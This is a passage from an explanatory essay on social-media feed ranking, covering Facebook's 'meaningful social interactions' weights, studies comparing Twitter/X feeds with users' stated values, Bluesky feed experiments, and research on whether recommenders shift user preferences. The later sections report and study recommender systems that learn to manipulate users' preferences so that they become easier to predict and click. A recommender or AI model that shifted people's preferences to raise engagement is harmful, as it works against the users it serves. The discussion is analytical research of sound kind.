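"Significant" meant at least five "tokens", which is roughly five words. A message or reshare also counted as significant if it included a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

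The survey found that people cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction, but the weights don't reflect this very well. If interactions between friends got full weight, they counted about three times as much as those between strangers, while a long comment counted 30 times as much as a like. Many people also said they put little value on having their posts reshared, yet even a plain reshare counted five times as much as a like.

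In an invented example, Facebook shows two posts, each to 1,000 friends of the person who wrote it. One is a photo of a new baby, which gets 100 likes and 2 long comments. The other is a false rumor about a local school, which gets 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 long comments, most of them arguing.

Baby photo: 100 × 1 + 2 × 30 = 160

School rumor: 10 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 10 × 30 = 410

A feed has to rank posts before people respond to them, so it uses predictions. In a simple version, the system multiplies the chance of each interaction by its points and adds up the results. If it predicts these two posts correctly, the photo is worth 0.16 points per viewer and the rumor 0.41. The rumor ranks higher, although ten times as many people liked the photo. (Real feeds are more complicated. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*,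 write that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of additional terms.)

The closeness multiplier gives some protection. If strangers had done all the arguing and reacting, the rumor would have scored 123, less than the photo. But the multiplier doesn't help when friends and relatives quarrel, and a large enough crowd of strangers can overcome it. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for writing it. Even if every commenter was a stranger and only half of the comments were long enough to count as significant, those 8,000 comments would be worth 72,000 points.

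Many people who write such comments mean to object. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* describes a December 2019 report in which a Facebook researcher noted that these users didn't know the algorithm would count their comments as meaningful engagement and show them more of the same. Their comments taught the algorithm the opposite of what they meant, unlike Harriet's choices in Russell's paperclip game.

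### More interaction, worse feeds

Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Its effect on the time people spent there is less clear. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 internal note recording a rise in time spent looking at the News Feed.

In repeated surveys that summer, many users told Facebook's data scientists that the quality of their feeds had declined. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that pursuing MSI no longer increased visits.

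There is no good evidence that the change improved well-being. *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023), an article about research on social media and the 2020 election, refers to an internal study in which even large changes to the ranking had no measurable effect on well-being. Iyer, who worked at the company for more than four years, and Schroeder caution that general measures of well-being rarely change in short experiments. They recommend asking people about specific experiences instead, such as whether they have seen something upsetting.

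### How publishers and parties adapted

In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", while their posts about animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti had a financial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher who looked into the complaint that November found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

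Political parties also adapted to the formula. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. The team attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told Facebook they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works."

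These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has a motive to blame the algorithm. There is also evidence against the idea that negative posts get more engagement on Facebook. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025), which covers six countries, found that negative news posts drew fewer reactions and comments than other news posts, and no more shares.

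Both findings could be right, because an attack on an opponent is only one kind of negative post. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Twitter in which posts about the opposing political side were shared about twice as often as posts about the author's own side. Other bad news, such as a report of a flood, gives readers nobody to argue with. A party that sees its attacks do well has a reason to write more of them, even if bad news in general does poorly.

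Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected posts from public pages and groups that more than 1,100 Americans followed. They found that the 2018 change sharply raised the political share of these posts, mainly because non-political content shrank. The study covers posts that could have reached these people, so it doesn't show what appeared in their feeds.

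A proxy gets worse as people adapt to it. In 2017, a long comment may well have been a sign that two people valued their conversation. Once publishers and political parties write posts to provoke long comments, such comments are much weaker evidence of that. Misleading thumbnails had already made clicks a less reliable signal on YouTube. A formula based on one year's survey therefore needs to be checked again after people have learned to exploit it.

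### Reshares and the "downstream" term

Facebook's researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019, one data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster.

Others later focused on a part of the algorithm called "downstream MSI", which moved a post up a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. For example, if the system predicted that a woman's cousins would argue about a health rumor after she reshared it, downstream MSI would move the rumor up her feed, whether or not it interested her.

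Early tests showed that lowering the term's influence on posts about civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other kinds of posts. In her memo about the meeting, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

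That condition made it hard for any correction to pass, because when the error is in the metric, a successful fix will often lower the score. Replacing the school rumor with the baby photo, for example, would lower MSI by 250 points, since the formula counts the argument as valuable.

Limiting the change to civic and health posts also required software to recognize those posts. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, employees wrote that the software missed many civic posts in countries at risk of violence. They planned a month-long test in those countries that would remove the downstream term from all posts and try two other ways of slowing reshares.

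In August 2021, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had come to think that the harms of relying on engagement for such topics outweighed the benefits. Iyer and Schroeder write that Facebook eventually reduced the effect of comments and shares for all content.

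### The angry reaction

At least one Facebook employee had asked whether making emoji reactions worth five likes would fill the feed with more controversial posts, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a *Washington Post* investigation. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

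Facebook cut the angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5 in early 2020, then to zero that September. According to Platformer, "love" and "sad" kept their extra weight. The choice of zero was partly about public relations, since staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend.

After the cut to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity did not change. So for years, this part of the formula had lowered the quality of what users saw without measurably increasing their activity.

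The cut left the larger problem in place, which was the number of points a long comment earned. With the other weights unchanged, the school rumor's score falls from 410 to 340 when an angry reaction is worth 1.5 points, and to 310 when it is worth nothing, which is still almost twice the baby photo's score.

Facebook could also demote posts that its software classified as bad, by halving their scores. But Nieman Lab reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top of people's feeds even after the cut.

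### The company's defense

Nick Clegg, then vice president of global affairs, denied in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that Facebook ignored inconvenient research. He argued that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweigh their benefits, so declining to adopt one does not mean nobody considered it. A spokesman added that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing long before Facebook existed. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why Facebook should have used MSI to judge whether a fix's drawbacks were too great.

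The evidence better supports the part of the change that favored friends and family. One internal memo reported that posts from close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and more meaningful to users. Facebook could have kept that benefit while giving much less weight to comments and reshares.

Facebook's experiments also suggest that people prefer a ranked feed to an unranked one. In February 2018, a researcher switched ranking almost entirely off for 0.05% of users. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that engagement dropped and people hid 50% more posts. They also spent more time scrolling and saw more ads, apparently because they had to search harder for interesting posts. In a longer test in 2020, time spent on Facebook fell by 20% over three months, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by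 70%.

So a feed without ranking is probably worse, but that doesn't justify the MSI weights. The ranked feed in these tests also included quality filters, and a better comparison would be with a feed that ranks posts by something other than engagement, as researchers later tried on Twitter. An employee quoted in Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, thought that because ranking hides posts from dull acquaintances, people can add hundreds of "friends" they don't care about, and may then be less willing to share anything personal.

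Another experiment suggests that Facebook's caution about losing engagement may have been bad for business. Facebook removed some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues write that platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test of that length would have been far too short to show that the filters kept people coming back.

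## Twitter and X: comparing feeds with what users say they value

When Facebook switched ranking off for some users, it mainly compared how much people used each version of the feed. In February 2023, researchers instead showed people posts from both Twitter's ranked and unranked feeds and asked whether they wanted to see posts like these. Later studies of X, Twitter's name since July 2023, compared the feed with people's broader values and tested rankings based on those values.

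### Twenty posts, rated one at a time

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. Two of the researchers, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, also co-wrote the 2020 paper that treats nearly all human behavior as evidence of what people want. Russell's center at Berkeley funded the work, according to an earlier draft by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023).

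Participants saw all the posts in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it (yes, no or indifferent). If a post was political, they also said how far left or right it was, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

The chronological feed tested whether a feed full of angry posts simply reflected its user's choice to follow angry people. If it did, the latest posts from the same accounts should be angry too. The yes-or-no question tested another possibility, that users like the angriest posts from those accounts best and have no way to ask for them.

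The researchers reported their results in standard deviations, which here measure how widely the ratings of chronological posts are spread around their average. An effect of 0.47 for anger means that the average ranked post was angrier than the average chronological post by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked post would be angrier than about 68% of chronological posts, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Ratings on a short scale don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the percentages in the table are only a rough guide.

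| What participants rated | Effect of the ranked feed, in standard deviations | Share of chronological posts the average ranked post would exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | 68% |
| Partisanship (distance from the political center) | +0.24 | 59% |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | 59% |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | 61% |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | 55% |
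| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 | 43% |
| Wanting to see posts like it, all posts | +0.06 | 52% |
| Wanting to see posts like it, political posts only | −0.18 | 43% |

The ranked feed made people feel more of every emotion in the survey, including sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, since platforms choose rankings that keep users coming back. For political posts alone, the effect on the author's anger was 0.75.

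The last two rows show that people slightly preferred the algorithm's picks across all posts, but liked its political picks less than the political posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm was probably decent at choosing the jokes and hobby posts people wanted, but poor at choosing political posts. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so usage favored that feed more clearly than people's answers to researchers did.

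The study looked at Twitter at a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also had to rate posts they might normally have scrolled past. The comparison may understate the algorithm's influence, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too.

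### Posts that conflict with people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They measured each person's values on a scale developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which has 19 values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model then labeled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. By checking which of those posts X had put in the person's main "For You" feed, the researchers could see which values X tended to amplify.

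The researchers compared lists of values using a rank correlation, which is negative if two lists tend to put the values in opposite orders. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values X amplified.

Both figures are modest. For any two of the 19 values, there was roughly a 60% chance that the accounts a person followed expressed the one they ranked higher more often than the other, and about a 45% chance that X amplified it more. The algorithm was therefore slightly worse than chance at promoting what people said they valued, even though the accounts they followed supplied posts that suited them fairly well. X gave the largest boosts to posts about obeying rules, keeping society secure and preserving tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

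| Match with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The mismatch was mostly among Democrats. When the researchers repeated the study, the Democrats' figure was again clearly negative, at −0.20, but the Republicans' was slightly positive, at 0.04. Neither group noticed how poor the match was, and on average, people in both parties thought the feed leaned a little toward their values.

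### What a reply means

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things that fit their values, but they also replied to posts they objected to. Replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions, but Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a 1% chance that a user will reply to a post counts as much as a 27% chance that they will like it. X may therefore show users more posts like the ones they argue with, as Facebook did with people who commented to object.

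A reply is even more ambiguous than the tap at midnight, because people sometimes argue with a post to act on their values. Someone may reply to a racist post because she believes strongly in equality. A system can learn a good deal about her values from that reply, but only if it takes account of what she wrote.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 interactions by 149 people, which suggests only about 65 replies. They say others still need to test the mechanism causally. They also found that the most popular posts on X mostly expressed values closer to those of Republicans. An algorithm that favored popular posts could therefore show Democrats posts that fit their values poorly, even if they never replied to anything. Stanford University's summary of the study, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, overstates the findings when it reports that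 users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study, likes and reposts fit people's values well.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the study some support in an August 2026 response quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said that X no longer favored replies in general, but that its reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds and that the company had known this. In July, X had multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data. The fix resembles Facebook's closeness multiplier and has the same weakness, because replies between friends can also be arguments.

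### Ranking posts by people's answers

Milli and colleagues also constructed a hypothetical feed from users' stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty posts 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed had more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility.

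But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Suppose twenty posts in a Democrat's feed include two attacks on Democrats and two on Republicans, and the Democrat says no to the first two and yes to the others. Ranking by those answers cuts the number of hostile posts in half, and both that remain attack Republicans. The new feed also did not significantly change how people felt about either side, compared with Twitter's ranking.

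Whether ranking by stated preference reduces people's bias toward their own group may depend on what divides the groups. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of Facebook, in which such ranking reduced bias toward people's own race or religion. They suggest that favoring one's own political side may be a more deliberate choice. If so, asking people to reflect on what they want to see won't remove that bias.

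With twenty posts and only three possible scores, many posts must tie, so the researchers tried changing the rule to break ties in favor of posts without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more posts from their own side. The change is attractive because it never puts a post that someone rejected above one they asked for. But the simulation had only twenty posts per person, half of them chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking. A platform with millions of posts might find polite ones from the other side that people would be glad to read.

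Companies might not lose much by giving users' survey answers more weight in ranking. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using these answers can improve retention. They also cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much those people liked and shared posts.

### Sliders for nineteen values

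Asking about every post is impractical, so Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tried asking people about their values once. A language model gives each post a score from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). The ranking then adds up the weighted scores, as Facebook's formula did with interactions:

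post's rank score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1. A post about nursing a sick parent, scored 6 for caring, gets 1 × 6 = 6 points. A colleague's boast about a promotion, scored 5 for achievement and 2 for power, gets 0.5 × 5 − 1 × 2 = 0.5 points.

In one experiment, the researchers tested whether people could recognize the result. After filling in a questionnaire about their values, 141 users of X compared two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and said which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so this is consistent with recognizing the feed about half the time and guessing the rest. People recognized feeds ranked by caring 90% of the time, but did no better than chance with feeds ranked by the value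 of not upsetting other people.

In the other experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognized their own feed 63.4% of the time, about what they would score by recognizing it in a quarter of cases and guessing in the rest. Those who moved only one slider did better (72.6%) than those who moved several (61.5%). Some people who could use all 19 sliders complained of too many options, while some who were limited to five wanted more.

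The new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. That is reasonable, but a correlation near zero does not show that X works against its users. The method also rearranged only posts that X had already selected for the "For You" feed.

People can also recognize a feed without being glad to have it. Each person used the controls in a single session, so nobody knows whether people would keep using such a feed or return to the old one. If they kept it, they might see only posts that confirm what they already believe. Epstein told 404 Media that such "value echo chambers" would be "a very scary and dark reality". Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down compared with other users, although somebody other than the user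 would then decide how much disagreement is good for them.

### Turning down the loudest accounts

Another experiment improved people's feeds without asking them what they valued. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues built feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders do this. Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the study, which appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post extremely often, and more to constructive discussion.

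The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed consistently showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more.

This is stronger evidence than the Twitter audit in one respect, because people used these feeds for weeks. It is weaker evidence about what users value, because the researchers chose what to demote. In Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, Brady said the team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and was only evening out whose voices people heard. That describes the treatment of frequent posters well, but demoting toxic posts is a decision about content, even if most users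 would agree with it. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results might not apply to X.

### Whether to believe what people say

Economists have usually trusted what people do over what they say, and a skeptic could dismiss the answers to the values questionnaire as people describing themselves too favorably. A man who says he values tolerance but spends his evenings in furious arguments may enjoy them.

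The answers in the Twitter audit suggest that participants were fairly honest. People trying to look good would presumably have asked for civil posts from both sides, but participants rejected posts from the other side while still wanting attacks on it. This also makes stated preference a worse remedy for hostility. Each person rated posts from both feeds, so someone who looked down on all political posts would have marked both feeds down. The wish to look good could still have skewed the comparison if people felt they ought to disapprove of angry posts in particular, since the ranked feed had more of them.

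People's behavior isn't consistent either. On X, likes matched people's stated values fairly well but replies did not, so a company that relies on behavior still has to choose which kind to use. The match with likes suggests that people weren't answering the questionnaire just to look good. Reposts are public, so people could also choose those to look good, but X had hidden people's likes from everyone except the post's author a few months before the study.

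*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that partly supports and partly weakens the skeptic's case. The researchers compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose from the first set and enjoyed it more, so their choices were a good guide to their enjoyment. But they felt their time was less well spent than with the second set, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

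What people value in life may not be what they want to read about, so a questionnaire about values can be a poor guide to what they want in a feed even when they answer honestly. A nurse who values caring above everything else may want jokes after a long shift. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people set all 19 sliders, the settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their questionnaire answers. Some of the mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found could therefore be what users want. The Twitter audit avoids this problem because participants answered questions about actual posts, but they did so only for posts they had seen. A company would have to guess their answers for other posts from their behavior, as YouTube does with its surveys.

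Behavioral data is available for every post and takes no extra effort from the user, but it can miss things people would readily report. In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. A company looking only at those counts would have concluded that its users didn't care which feed they had.

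## Whether recommenders change the preferences they measure

Clicks, watch time and comments can be poor measures of what people want, and Russell claims that a system built to maximize clicks will also change what people want. In *Human Compatible*, he writes that the way to get more clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because a feed can then show people items they are likely to click. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism.

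A question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, gives a good reason to doubt that recommenders change people's preferences. The writer accepts that a sophisticated enough system would, but suspects that changing people is hard, so today's algorithms would gain far more by showing people what they already like. Whether Russell is right depends on whether training rewards changing people, whether a system can learn how to do it, and whether the feeds people use have done it.

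### What the training objective rewards

Some recommenders, which researchers call myopic, maximize only the immediate response, such as the next click. YouTube's 2016 ranking model, which estimated the watch time for each video, was close to myopic. Other recommenders maximize engagement over a long series of recommendations, usually through reinforcement learning.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Each evening, a woman wants either cooking videos (60% of evenings) or political videos (40%), and she clicks only on the kind she wants. Suppose that showing her a political video on Monday raises the chance that she wants politics on Tuesday to 90%, while showing her a cooking video doesn't change her tastes.

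| Shown on Monday | Expected clicks on Monday | Best choice for Tuesday | Expected clicks on Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.6 | Cooking | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Politics | 0.4 | Politics | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A myopic system shows her cooking on Monday. A system trained on the two-day total shows her politics, which loses 0.2 clicks on Monday and gains 0.3 on Tuesday. She becomes easier to predict but no keener on videos, since she still wants exactly one topic each evening. The system can learn this without any concept of a preference, from records in which people who saw politics first clicked more later.

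Over two days, the change is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of wanting politics above 80%. Over ten evenings, a lasting rise from 40% to 63% is enough. The further into the future the training optimizes, the smaller the changes that are worth making.

The total also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, since the same numbers could come from someone discovering a love of opera. And a rise in clicks doesn't prove that her preferences changed. As the forum post points out, a system can also gain clicks by introducing people to a channel they hadn't known about but would have liked all along.

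Russell's book describes the objective as maximizing the probability of a click on the items presented, which by itself is myopic. His argument applies much better to systems trained for long-run results. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports that such training is becoming more common, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. It also cites earlier studies in which myopic systems had undesirable effects on users. If watching cooking videos makes the woman like cooking more, a system that always shows her the video she is most likely to click will narrow her tastes, even though its objective doesn't reward that.

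### Changing simulated users

Carroll, Russell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. They represent each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is highest when the two directions match and negative when they are opposite. Users choose items by the same exponential formula that Jeon and colleagues use, except that β, the reliability of their choices, depends on their preferences. β has a peak at 80° and a higher one at 270°, so users with preferences near those angles are more predictable.

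The users' preferences start near 130°. After each choice, their preferences move toward ones that would suit the items they expect to see, though they stay partly attached to what they already like. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

The long-run recommender pulled users strongly away from where they started and concentrated them in one region of the circle. The myopic recommender did the same, but less strongly. The researchers then scored the items users had chosen by their preferences at the time, by their starting preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

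| Recommender | Value by preferences at the time | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender did best when judged by the preferences users had at the time, but the same items were worth nothing to them when judged by their starting preferences. A company looking at ordinary engagement figures would see only the success.

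The penalty in the last row discourages preference shifts outside a range that the researchers consider safe. They define the range by two reference points: no change, and the change that random recommendations would have produced. They then trained the recommender to do well by all three measures at once. This brought users' preferences much closer to both reference points, but it cut engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalized long-run system. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. That is fair when the comparison is with the myopic system, where the loss is about 8%, but a company already using the long-run system would probably disagree.

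A company would also need to forecast these shifts before releasing a new recommender. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to do this using past recommendations and choices. It ranked the penalized and unpenalized systems correctly, but it could be badly wrong about how harmful a system was. For one unpenalized recommender, it estimated a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

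The simulation shows that a system can learn to change people when doing so serves its objective. It provides little evidence of how often that happens, because the researchers deliberately built a world in which changing people would serve that objective. They write that nobody has yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice, a far more cautious position than the one in Russell's book.

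### Which changes to allow

Both reference points have faults. Penalizing all change would make a recommender less likely to help anyone acquire a new taste. Random recommendations are not neutral, because they reflect whatever the platform has most of. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalize some harmless systems, and they accept this for the sake of caution.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that no range of acceptable preference changes can work unless the system knows which preferences people want to have. In one example, a person dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them. A recommender that gradually changed this taste would help that person, even if random recommendations would never have changed it. Someone else may enjoy a certain kind of film but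 wish they didn't, and would not want a recommender to strengthen that taste.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders ask people's permission before changing their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. A system could also tell users what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and ask whether that is right. Asking permission would require the system to predict how each recommendation will change a person, which is very hard. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a system might get around this requirement by changing what people want to want.

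Whether people approve of a change in their preferences also depends on when they are asked. Someone drawn into an extreme movement may be delighted with their new opinions, although the prospect would have horrified them a year earlier. Russell lists both this problem and the incentive to make preferences easier to satisfy among the open questions for his approach. His first principle doesn't settle them, since a machine that has to satisfy people's preferences could do very well by making people easy to please.

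### How people reach extreme videos

YouTube is the usual example of a recommender that radicalizes people. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) tracked the browsers of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, recording both what they watched and what YouTube recommended. Only 6% watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. About 85% of views of these videos came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Roughly half came through links from outside YouTube, not much more than the 42% for mainstream news.

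The researchers also counted "rabbit holes", in which someone follows a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. These were rare, making up 0.01% of video visits, but they happened to 3% of participants. Three percent of American adults would be more than seven million people.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the algorithm's influence from the viewer's own choices. They had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos that a real person had watched. One account then continued with that person's next 60 videos, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations. These three accounts watched videos that were less partisan on average than the first account's, and the gap was largest for people who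 watched a lot of far-right content. When an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos.

This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing such viewers further right in 2021 and 2022. It is much weaker evidence against Russell, because an automated account has no preferences to change. The real viewers may have acquired their preferences from years of earlier recommendations, and people can first find the channels they subscribe to through recommendations. Both studies took place after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content. Chen and colleagues note that the people most susceptible may already have been radicalized by then.

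*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recommendations change opinions, using a site built to resemble YouTube. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, some people got recommendations that mostly agreed with the last video they had watched, while others got an even mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no substantial effect on their attitudes. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

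### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

Researchers working with Meta ran much longer experiments around the 2020 US election, moving some consenting users to chronological feeds for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

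*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 users that kept the algorithm but showed some of them less content from friends, pages and groups on their own political side. This content made up 36% of the feed in the treated group and 54% in the control group. After up to three months, the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

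The chronological-feed experiment may have made Facebook's algorithm look more benign than usual. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the experiment's control group.

### Two experiments on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that reordering people's feeds changed their affective polarization after only a week. In the summer of 2024, they gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, such as posts supporting political violence. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

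Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the national trend. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero or above four degrees. The posts also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but this effect had worn off by the final survey.

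The researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment shows how a feed can affect people, not how X's own ranking does. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's ranking directly in the summer of 2023 by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the study could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

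Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching in the opposite direction had no comparable effect.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. Those who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts. This may also be why switching Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds had so little effect, since they had already used the algorithmic feeds for years. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users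 in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and that could account for some of the difference.

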